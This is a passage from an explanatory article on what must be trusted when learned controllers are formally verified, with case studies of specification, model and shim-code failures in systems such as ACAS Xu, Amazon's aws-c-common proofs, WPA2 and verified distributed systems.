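# What must be trusted when a learned controller is formally verified, and documented cases where the trust failed

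## What a guarantee on a learned controller says and what it assumes

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next. Engineers write most controllers by hand. A training algorithm produces a learned controller by adjusting a neural network, a decision tree or a small program, using recorded examples or trial runs, until the result controls the machine well. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing only covers the cases tried. Researchers have applied formal verification to learned controllers for tasks such as car following, aircraft collision avoidance and drug dosing.

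Such a proof establishes a fact about a mathematical description of the machine. To apply it to the machine itself, people must also assume, without proof, that the description fits the physics, that the sensors are accurate, and that the computer's calculations match the mathematics. If any of these assumptions is false, the machine can crash even though the proof contains no error.

### The control loop and the policy inside it

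At each step, a controlled machine's sensors take a reading, and a function called the policy, or controller, maps that reading to an action. Motors carry out the action, and the machine moves according to physics until the next reading. Engineers call the machine's body and its surroundings the plant. The policy and the plant, acting on each other step after step, make up the closed loop.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, from which a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and the angle between its heading and that line, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place. Earlier work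 on the same aircraft assumed one decision per second, so each decision governs five metres of taxiway. A bad estimate of p changes the aircraft's path and therefore every later picture. Because of this feedback, a policy can steer a machine into danger even when each of its decisions looks sensible on its own.

A learned policy can be a neural network, a decision tree or a short program. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often max(0, x), known as ReLU. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the gap is under ten metres, and has an action at the end of each branch. Policy programs can be written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one purpose, in this case writing policies that people and tools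 can analyse. Trees and short programs have few enough branches that a tool can often check them one by one. Networks are harder to check. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, found that many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with ReLU-like functions, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are much larger and which these tools mostly cannot analyse.

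### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that every behaviour of the modelled system meets a specification. The specification is the formal statement to be proved, including the starting conditions. Guarantees on learned controllers vary widely in how much of the control loop they cover.

The most limited kind of guarantee concerns the network alone. A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a specification, shows that no input in a chosen set produces a forbidden output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading tool does this. The tool computes a linear lower bound on the quantity of interest over a box of inputs. If the bound stays above the threshold throughout the box, every input in it meets the specification. Otherwise, the tool splits the box in two and tries again, processing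 tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The result is "verified", "falsified" (with a counterexample, an input that violates the specification) or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Such a property does not model physics or time. A network may satisfy "brake whenever the obstacle is under 20 metres away" for every possible input, but a car arriving at motorway speed will still hit the obstacle. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) state in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that analysing the network alone cannot justify the safety of the system it controls.

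A bounded-time guarantee covers the plant as well as the controller. It relies on the reachable set, which is all the states the modelled system can reach from the allowed starting states. The verifier takes a box of starting states, computes a region certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats this from each new region for a fixed number of steps. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, no run of the model from that box reaches one within those steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a formal definition with eleven entries that someone must supply before the computation can begin. The neural network is one, and the others include the starting states, the equations of motion, the disturbances to allow for, the time step, the number of steps and the unsafe states.

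Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's friendly competition among tools of this type, in which four tools worked on twelve benchmark problems. In one problem, a car is following another when the car in front suddenly slows down. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each sets the follower's acceleration every tenth of a second. The tools have to prove that, for the next five seconds, the follower keeps a safe distance, defined as ten metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. A successful proof therefore covers fifty decisions by the network and nothing after the five seconds. One of the tools, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously instead of every tenth of a second, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

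Extending the guarantee from five seconds to an hour takes more than extra computing time, because the error grows with each step. Each computed region is a little larger than the true set of states, and the next step starts from that enlarged region, including the impossible states. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that deciding more often usually makes a controller better but shrinks the area that the tools can certify as safe, because it packs more steps into the same time. A controller can therefore fail verification because of accumulated error, so the failure is weak evidence of danger.

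To prove safety without a time limit, researchers look for an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Li and colleagues use sets of states for this. If every state in a set leads to a state in the same set, the system can never leave it. Checking a single step is then enough to cover all time, and the hard part is finding such a set.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that damages the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick a dose every 12 hours from a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network must meet one condition. Whenever the current concentration is at or below the safe limit, that concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose must be too. A network verifier checks this condition for all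 allowed inputs. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then checks the proof that extends the result from one dose to any number of doses. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next is given. The concentration left from earlier doses can then only fall, so the same condition applies again at each new dose.

### The safety formula

Guarantees about the closed loop for all time have a common shape:

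pre → [(control; plant)*] post

Here "pre" is the starting condition and "post" is the condition that makes a state safe. "Control; plant" is one round of the loop, in which the policy acts and then physics runs until the next decision. The star means any number of rounds, including none. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of what is inside", whatever the policy chooses and however long physics runs within the permitted time. The whole formula means that if pre holds at the start, post holds after any number of rounds. Teuber and colleagues write it in differential dynamic logic, whose programs can combine differential equations with ordinary assignments and choices, so one formula can describe both the car and its software.

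An invariant, inv, reduces the formula to three smaller claims: pre implies inv, one round preserves inv, and inv implies post. Later rounds need no separate proof because each starts from a state where inv holds, just as the first did.

The "control" in the formula can be a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each state, rather than one particular policy. A policy may choose any action in the envelope. Teuber and colleagues use this to bring in neural networks. In their car-following example, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations under conditions on the gap and the relative speed. They first prove the envelope safe without reference to a network. They then derive a condition on the network alone, requiring its action to lie inside the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a network verifier confirms this condition,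 the formula holds with the network as "control". The condition is too weak to prove safety by itself, but combined with the envelope proof it establishes safety for all time.

Their theorem, however, assumes that the network verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. The theorem does not show that any given verifier is sound.

### The trusted base

Software engineers have long called such conditions the trusted computing base. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper on proving operating-system code correct, defines this as everything people rely on for correct operation that lies outside the verification effort, and states that no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully complete. For a controlled machine, the trusted base has to include physics and sensors as well as software. It consists of everything unproved whose failure can make the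 guarantee false of the real system.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains how a correct proof can accompany a false conclusion. It separates an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is about a particular machine in a particular environment. If the abstract guarantee holds, and the assumptions are true of that machine in that environment, then the operational guarantee holds too. A proof checker can confirm the abstract guarantee but not the assumptions, which concern physical things such as tyres, lenses and weather. If a tyre slips when in the model it grips, the proof is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to expect the machine to come through unharmed, although it may.

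The dosing controller shows how ordinary such assumptions are. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the network verifier's answer enters the Rocq proof as an axiom, with no certificate that Rocq could check, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof. Their model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. Their theorem also has a small gap. Its total concentration includes only the doses that the controller gives. Drug already in the patient's blood at the start influences the first dose but is then left out of the sum. The induction is valid for this sum, which is not quite the actual concentration in the patient. A proof checker cannot detect this gap, though giving the network the measured concentration at every dose would probably close it.

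A stronger guarantee usually needs a larger trusted base. A property of the network alone doesn't involve a model of the plant, so an error in that model cannot make it false. A guarantee that the system will always be safe depends on the model being right for as long as the machine runs.

Papers report their assumptions unevenly. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, extracted 423 assumptions and gave them 637 labels. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even though networks are common in the systems concerned. These figures count only what authors wrote down, and some assumptions about sensing are included in broader statements about the model. The low share for sensing more likely means that many authors assumed accurate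 sensing without saying so than that sensors seldom matter.

### A robot in a corridor

A small example makes the trusted base concrete. It comes from Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, a toolchain that turns verified models into verified machine code. A wheeled robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. Its distance to the wall is d, its speed is v, and its top speed is V. The longest time that can pass between two decisions is ε. The parts of the safety formula are:

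- pre: d ≥ 0 (and V and ε are not negative)
- control: either stop, or, only if d ≥ εV, drive at any speed v between 0 and V
- plant: d shrinks at the rate v, for a time of at most ε
- post: d ≥ 0

The test d ≥ εV passes if the robot could drive at full speed until the latest possible moment of its next decision without reaching the wall. The robot in the experiments had a top speed V of 25 cm/s and took 0.18 to 0.22 seconds per round, so with ε = 0.22 s the threshold εV is 5.5 cm.

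The invariant is d ≥ 0 itself. It holds at the start because pre implies it. Suppose it also holds when a round begins, and let t ≤ ε be the time until the next decision.

- If the robot stops, then v = 0 and the distance is still d.
- If the robot drives, then d ≥ εV. It covers a distance of vt, and vt ≤ Vε ≤ d, so the new distance d − vt is at least 0.

Either way, d ≥ 0 at the end of the round, and therefore after any number of rounds. Since t can be any time up to ε, the argument also covers the moments between decisions. Bohrer and colleagues use a finer condition for those moments, d ≥ v(ε − t), which means the robot always has room for the rest of the current round. Both sides shrink at the same rate v, so if the condition holds when the round begins, it holds until the round ends.

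Suppose the robot starts 75 cm from the wall, drives at its full speed of 25 cm/s, and every round takes the full 0.22 s. It moves 5.5 cm closer each round. After twelve rounds it is 9 cm away and may drive on. After thirteen it is 3.5 cm away, fails the test and stops. If it instead read exactly 5.5 cm, it would pass the test and reach d = 0 still at full speed, just as it made the decision to stop. The specification counts this as safe, but in this worst case an error of a millimetre or a millisecond in the wrong direction would put the robot into the wall.

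Bohrer and colleagues tested simple speed rules on the robot and did not mention training, but the proof does not depend on where v comes from. The verified rule is a control envelope, and a learned policy can choose the speed inside it. The remaining check involves only the policy, which must output exactly 0 whenever d is below 5.5 cm and between 0 and 25 cm/s otherwise. A decision tree or a DSL program can jump from 0 to full speed at the threshold, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output must stay at 0 up to 5.5 cm and can only rise continuously from there.

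With that check done, the formula holds for the learned policy. Seven more things must be true for the robot to stay clear of the wall in an actual corridor.

1. The specification: d ≥ 0 has to be what people mean by safe, and the starting conditions have to hold when someone switches the robot on.
2. The plant model: the distance has to shrink at the commanded speed and no faster, a command of zero has to stop the robot at once, the wall has to stay where it is, and no round may last longer than 0.22 s.
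3. The simulator, where there is one: the proof above needs none, but if somebody measured V or ε in simulation, the simulated robot has to match the real one in those respects.
4. Perception: the number that the program uses for d must never exceed the true distance, although this robot's laser sensor can be off by up to 3 cm in either direction.
5. The policy language: the test d ≥ εV and the command v = 0 have to mean the same thing in the running program as in the proof.
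6. Computer arithmetic: the proof treats d, V and ε as real numbers, so rounding and overflow in the processor must never turn a failed test into a passed one.
7. The verifier: the program that accepted the proof must not contain an error that lets a false statement through.

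## The specification and the code outside the proof

The corridor robot's specification counts reaching the wall at full speed as safe, though most people would call that a crash. A proof checker cannot detect the mismatch, because neither the system nor the specification contains what people meant by "safe".

A system can be dangerous even when the theorem proved about it is true, for three reasons. The property may be so weak or badly formed that dangerous systems also satisfy it. The property may describe only the policy when the danger arises in the closed loop. Or the verified code may behave as proved while unverified code alongside it fails. For learned controllers, the best evidence comes from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The other well-documented cases involve ordinary software, for which one group published proofs and another later looked for errors.

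### Vacuous and weak specifications

The safety formula, pre → [(control; plant)*] post, is an "if … then" statement, so it is true whenever its "if" part, the starting condition pre, is false. Suppose somebody mistypes pre so that it requires a top speed both above 25 cm/s and below 20 cm/s. No robot can meet that condition, so the formula is vacuously true for every controller, including one that always drives at the wall.

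The control part can go wrong in the same way, and the mistake is harder to see there. The corridor robot may always stop, but it may drive only if d ≥ εV. If someone leaves out the option to stop, the program permits no action at 3.5 cm from the wall. The formula remains provable, because differential dynamic logic discards any run that fails a test and the square brackets cover only the runs that pass. The actual robot would probably continue with its last command, which was to drive at full speed. Trying to prove separately that the envelope contains at least one action in every state of the invariant would expose the omission.

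Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, collect small examples of such mistakes. In one, they specify a whole number v that equals both 0 and 1. Most tools for the B method, a formal development method used in industry, would report this specification as "100% proven", along with the assertion that 0 = 1. The contradiction becomes apparent only when a programmer has to supply a value for v. Some levels of security certification require a formal specification but no formal implementation, so the contradiction may never be found. Jaeger and Hardin also recall a well-known example of a database of people in which every new entry needs a father and a mother who are already entered. Because the database starts empty, nobody can ever be added. Jaeger and Hardin favour tools that, for each statement of the form "for every x, if P then Q", also require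 a proof that some x satisfies P.

Mistakes like these also go unnoticed in industrial proofs. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year re-examining Amazon's proofs for aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures used by other Amazon software, including an encryption kit. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs covering over 20,000 lines. Each resembles a unit test in that it prepares inputs, calls one function and asserts something about the result, but it leaves the input values open. CBMC, a bounded model checker, then searches for any values up to a size limit that would make an assertion fail. Priya and colleagues moved all 169 proofs to another model checker, SeaHorn. They describe seven bugs, six of them in the specifications and their supporting code.

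One of the six shows how a tool can detect vacuity. In simplified form, the proof contained this check:

if (a < b − 5 and a ≥ b + 5) then assert (c > 0)

The engineer had written "and" where "or" was right, so no value of b could satisfy the condition. If b is 20, for example, a would have to be both below 15 and at least 25. Because no run reaches the assertion, no run can violate it, and the model checker reports success whatever the value of c. It would do the same for "assert (0 = 1)". Vacuity detection also checks whether any run can reach each assertion and warns the user if none can.

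The faulty check was in the proof of a function that swaps two items in a priority queue, and it had been there for at least two years. CBMC's coverage report had listed the assertion as never executed, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports also list lines that are unexecuted for good reasons, so it is not obvious when a report indicates a failure. Vacuity detection can miss an unreachable assertion too, because a compiler may delete it as dead code before it reaches the verifier. Priya and colleagues had found no satisfactory way to prevent this.

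Another proof passed with a wrong assertion because the engineers had restricted the inputs. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and returns an error if the product is too large to fit in 64 bits. The assertion should have confirmed that the product was too large, but it tested the sum a + b instead. Because the full check took too long, the engineers had limited a to two values, 0 and the largest 64-bit number. The product always fits when a is 0, and when a is at its maximum, the sum is too large whenever the product is, so the assertion held. SeaHorn was fast enough to do without the restriction, and when Priya and colleagues removed it, they got a counterexample. If a and b are both 2³², for instance, the product is 2⁶⁴, which is too large by one, but the sum is only 2³³.

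The bug with the widest consequences was in the definition of a valid byte buffer. A buffer has a capacity and a length, which is the part in use. The definition should have required a block of memory to exist whenever the capacity is above zero, but it tested the length instead. A buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes, a length of zero and no memory behind it therefore counted as valid. Every correct buffer also satisfies the faulty definition, so ordinary unit tests never failed. Priya and colleagues first assumed that a request for memory always succeeds, which made some assertions vacuous. When they let requests fail, as they can on a real computer, one of Amazon's proofs broke, revealing the bug. In response, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC-based proofs, and its engineers found and fixed numerous other issues. They also changed the multiplication check, but the vacuous check in the priority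 queue was still there when the paper came out.

A specification can also contain no errors and still leave out something that matters. WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, begins with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the KRACK attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The attacker blocks the device's final message, so the access point repeats the one before it. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the packet counter that makes each packet's encryption unique. Two different packets were then encrypted with the same keystream, so an attacker who could guess the content of one could read the other.

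The attack does not reveal the key or forge any handshake message, so the 2005 theorem remained true. The theorem covered which key the two sides hold, but not how often a device may install it. Vendors fixed the flaw with updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key already in use. Similarly, the corridor robot's formula does not require the robot to move, though this omission is harmless.

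### Safe answers from the network, collisions in the loop

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of over two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

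*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and applied it to ten properties of this system. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks it checked. Across all ten properties, it tested 171 property-network pairs, proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated a single property, about distant and slow intruders. That behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

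Each of these properties concerns one output from one network, with no aircraft moving. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advisories steer a moving aircraft. They assumed exact sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once and turns at exactly the stated rate, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions all favour the system, so a failure under them cannot be attributed to bad weather or slow pilots.

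Their method avoids analysing the inside of the networks. A preprocessing step rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach a network. This leaves a finite number of distinct inputs, and a computer can simply run the network on each. The analysis then works backwards from collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation left:

1. Take a small region of collision states.
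2. Compute exactly which states one second earlier could have led into it.
3. Keep only those in which a network really would have issued the advisory that leads there.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, nothing leads to that collision. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it describes an encounter that starts harmlessly and ends in a collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

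Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cases and usually found a counterexample within a minute. The original networks also allowed collisions. In one encounter, the aircraft is slow and collides with the intruder even though the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. The requirement to turn when an intruder approaches does not prevent this collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to +180°. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely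 cause.

Random simulation finds few such encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the same number the developers had used in an earlier evaluation. They averaged 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07, or one collision in about fourteen batches, when the vertical separation shrank during the encounter.

The analysis also proved that the rounded system is safe against every straight-flying intruder in the operating range when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The check covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the original networks, whose inputs are not on the grid. The original system has a collision at 964 feet per second.

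The theorems in this case held, but the inference from good network outputs to safe flight failed. *Reluplex* did not make that inference. The networks were an early prototype, and earlier closed-loop proofs had covered only particular scenarios or similar, simpler systems.

The vertical counterpart, VCAS, issues advisories to climb or descend, and has a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues tested whether the advisories from eight of these networks always stay inside a control envelope for collision avoidance that other researchers had already proved safe. They began with intruders in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses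 it to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

The two successful proofs are correct, but they don't guarantee safety for an aircraft that uses the whole system. The system changes networks whenever the advisory changes, so an encounter that starts with a safe network can continue with an unsafe one. The proofs also leave out "clear of conflict" and cover only intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues looked at climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for the two networks that had been proved safe, too.

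This kind of failure is at least informative. For level flight, the analysis lists every unsafe region. Engineers can use such a list to retrain a network or to decide where a simple, verified fallback controller must take over in an emergency.

### Unproved code around a proved core

A learned policy runs inside other software, which reads the sensors, converts units, passes the numbers to the policy and sends its output to the motors. Proofs about the closed loop usually leave this software out. The most thorough study of errors at such a boundary, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), concerns servers rather than robots. It examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, each of which must keep copies of data consistent across several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave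 like a single one, even if some of them crash. Chapar follows a looser rule called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see an effect must also be able to see its cause.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications and guessed where an assumption might be false. They then ran the systems under a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating system return errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they found 16 bugs in total.

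| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code joining the proved program to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi erases its old backup before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification permits a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepts a program although the prover crashed |
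| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The shim layer and the other code at the border typically amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, which also includes the operating system and the verifier. Most of the failures in this code were mundane. Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over UDP, a network protocol that may lose or duplicate packets. After a duplicate, an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could read a reply without being able to read the message it answered, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers answered that the consistency guarantee holds if the communication behaves as the proof assumes, and suggested fixes such as acknowledging messages or giving up UDP. They were right about the theorem,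 but the surrounding code did not satisfy its explicit assumption about the network.

The lead server in a Verdi system crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A recursive function in code that a tool had generated from the verified source ran out of stack memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited. A controller can break a similar assumption about time if its policy takes longer to compute than the longest gap between decisions that the proof assumes.

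IronFleet's specification does not require each client request to take effect exactly once, which Fonseca and colleagues considered a bug and IronFleet's developers did not. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so servers often receive it twice, and IronFleet contains code to ignore the repeat. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers confirmed that the requirement was missing. They had already known this, and their definition of correctness did not include it, so they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, an application programmer who expected the guarantee to include this requirement would have been wrong.

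Chapar's specification bug was an assertion in an example client that could never fail. It checked that a post was not empty, but it ran only if the post had the text "Uploaded". It was supposed to check that the photo was there. The developers agreed to apply the correction.

The seven-line patch suggests a general test for weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not depend on the missing piece, and a person can decide whether it should. To find such a piece, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function in IronFleet, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. The same test would work on a policy. If the proof still succeeds after someone removes the rule for emergency braking, the specification probably doesn't cover emergencies.

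Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the proved parts, although protocols are hard to implement and they looked specifically for such errors during a search of more than eight months. In a one-year sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, and three research prototypes are a small sample. A difference is still to be expected, because a proved component can violate its specified property only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. A bug in the shim layer requires only one mistake. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three, had no shim bugs.

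The proofs of Amazon's library also leave out some code in a less visible way. When engineers compile the library for CBMC, versions written for the model checker replace some of its functions, and CBMC does not analyse the originals. One of the originals tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. It breaks a C rule about how programs may access memory, so the compiler may produce code that returns false when every byte is zero. Priya and colleagues found this flaw with SeaHorn, which analyses the library as the compiler receives it, but they did not know whether it causes errors in production. They noticed the same problem in Amazon's correction to the multiplication proof. In verification mode, the library's multiplication and the corrected assertion both use CBMC's own overflow test, so the proof examines none of the code that ordinary users run.

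Proving all the surrounding code correct is often too much work, but there are easier ways to check where proved and unproved code meet. Fonseca and colleagues tested only the unproved parts and their connections, which let their tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft went further with a system for running trustworthy cloud applications. The engineers wrote a formal specification of how its servers reach agreement and used a model checker to look for errors in the design. They then made the program, 63,000 lines of C++, record what it does, and checked whether the specification permits each recorded run. These checks run automatically as the program changes. The work uncovered six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect users. Checking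 recorded runs is weaker than proving that the code meets the specification, because each recording covers only one run, but it does provide direct evidence on whether the two describe the same system.

### Reading the bounds in a claim

Some limits of a proof appear in the wording of its claim. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company's Claude model wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. They show that test programs built from these libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running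 Linux.

- "Any input" is much stronger than testing. There are about 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes, far more than anyone could try, and the proofs cover all of them and all longer ones up to the limit.
- "Up to a set size" leaves larger files out. Some memory errors occur only when a size passes four gigabytes and no longer fits in a 32-bit number. A program can have such an error and still satisfy the theorem.
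- "Cannot crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. A library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could pass.
- The entry points are about two per library. A function that none of them calls is not covered.
- The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V chips, which removes the compiler from the trusted base on those chips. Most laptops and phones have other processors, and the same source code becomes different machine code there.

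According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to make it crash. One advantage is that people had written those tests earlier for another purpose, so nobody had shaped them to make the proofs easy. However, the proofs don't cover anything the tests weren't written to check. Within those limits, the proofs were more thorough than the tests. While constructing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

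A count of "verified" functions also needs care, because it can include functions with no written specification. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a campaign covering the 33,955 functions in the code that comes with the Rust programming language. A tool automatically generated proof attempts for 16,748 of them, and 11,970 succeeded. For 11,675 of these, nobody had written down what the function should do, so the proofs rule out certain memory and arithmetic errors, but the function might still return a wrong answer. Only 989 functions, most of them with handwritten proofs, have passed a check against a formal contract. The tool also cannot detect some types of error, such as two threads interfering with each other's data. The paper states these limits and breaks the total down by category.

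A proof about a learned controller usually holds only for a limited length of time, set of starting states or range of speeds. The car-following proofs in the tool competition cover only five seconds, and the ACAS Xu proof requires an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more. These limits are easily lost when someone shortens the result to "proved safe". Verification tools can help by making such limits visible. The main tool in the Rust campaign follows each loop for a limited number of iterations and reports a failure if the loop could run longer.

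Sometimes a better specification removes the bound. Amazon's proof covered a function that reads the first item of a linked list, in which each item points to the next. The proof built complete lists up to a maximum length, so it held only for lists up to that length. Priya and colleagues instead gave the function a list with one real item, whose pointer to the next item held an arbitrary, possibly invalid address. If the function had followed that pointer, the model checker would have reported a memory error. It reported none, so the function never looks beyond the first item, and the proof holds for lists of any length.

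## The model of the physical system

The corridor robot's proof relies on a physical model with only two assumptions: the distance to the wall shrinks at the commanded speed, and at most 0.22 seconds pass between decisions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof carries over to a real machine only to the extent that such a model is adequate.

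### What a plant model contains

A plant model starts with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. For the car-following problem of the tool competition, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe each car with three equations:

- x′ = v
- v′ = a
- a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

A prime stands for the rate of change, x is the position, v the speed, a the acceleration and c the acceleration the controller commands. The last equation makes the car respond gradually, so about 63% of a sudden change in c takes effect within half a second. The term with v² represents air drag. The numbers 2 and 0.0001 are parameters. Engineers fit such numbers to measurements, and the right values change when a car carries a heavy load or its tyres wear.

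No equation matches a real vehicle exactly, so many models add a disturbance, an unknown term that can take any value within a stated bound. If the bound is very small, a proof that includes the disturbance still covers almost no error in the model. In another competition problem, a network has ten seconds to steer a small vehicle to a target, and the disturbance in its acceleration is at most 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, this can shift the vehicle by only half a centimetre in ten seconds under the same commands.

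A model also needs limits on what the motors and brakes can do. When Teuber and colleagues verified their car-following network, they set maximum acceleration and braking to 100. In m/s², that is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. A car closing on another at 20 m/s would then need 2 metres to match its speed, compared with 25 metres at a more realistic 8 m/s². The theorem is correct for these limits, but applying it to a road car would require repeating the network check with realistic ones.

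Finally, the model must specify when the controller acts. The competition's car-following problem assumes a decision exactly every 0.1 seconds, so its proofs do not cover a controller that sometimes takes 0.12 seconds. The highway model in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) allows any delay up to a limit T, regular or irregular. The choice of timing model can change the verification result. In the 2025 competition, the tool immrax, which models networks as reacting continuously, got different results from the other tools on two of the twelve problems.

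A command takes time to act, and a limit on the time between decisions does not include this delay. On a brake test bench, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues measured a dead time of 0.14 seconds between the pressure command and the first response (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). In the highway model, a new acceleration takes effect at once. At 30 m/s, this dead time would add 4.2 metres to the stopping distance.

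### Two wrong numbers in the corridor

The corridor robot may drive at 25 cm/s whenever it is at least 5.5 cm from the wall, because it covers 5.5 cm in 0.22 seconds. Suppose it is exactly 5.5 cm away and the next decision comes after 0.30 seconds, perhaps because another program kept the processor busy. In that time the robot would travel 7.5 cm, which is 2 cm more than its distance from the wall.

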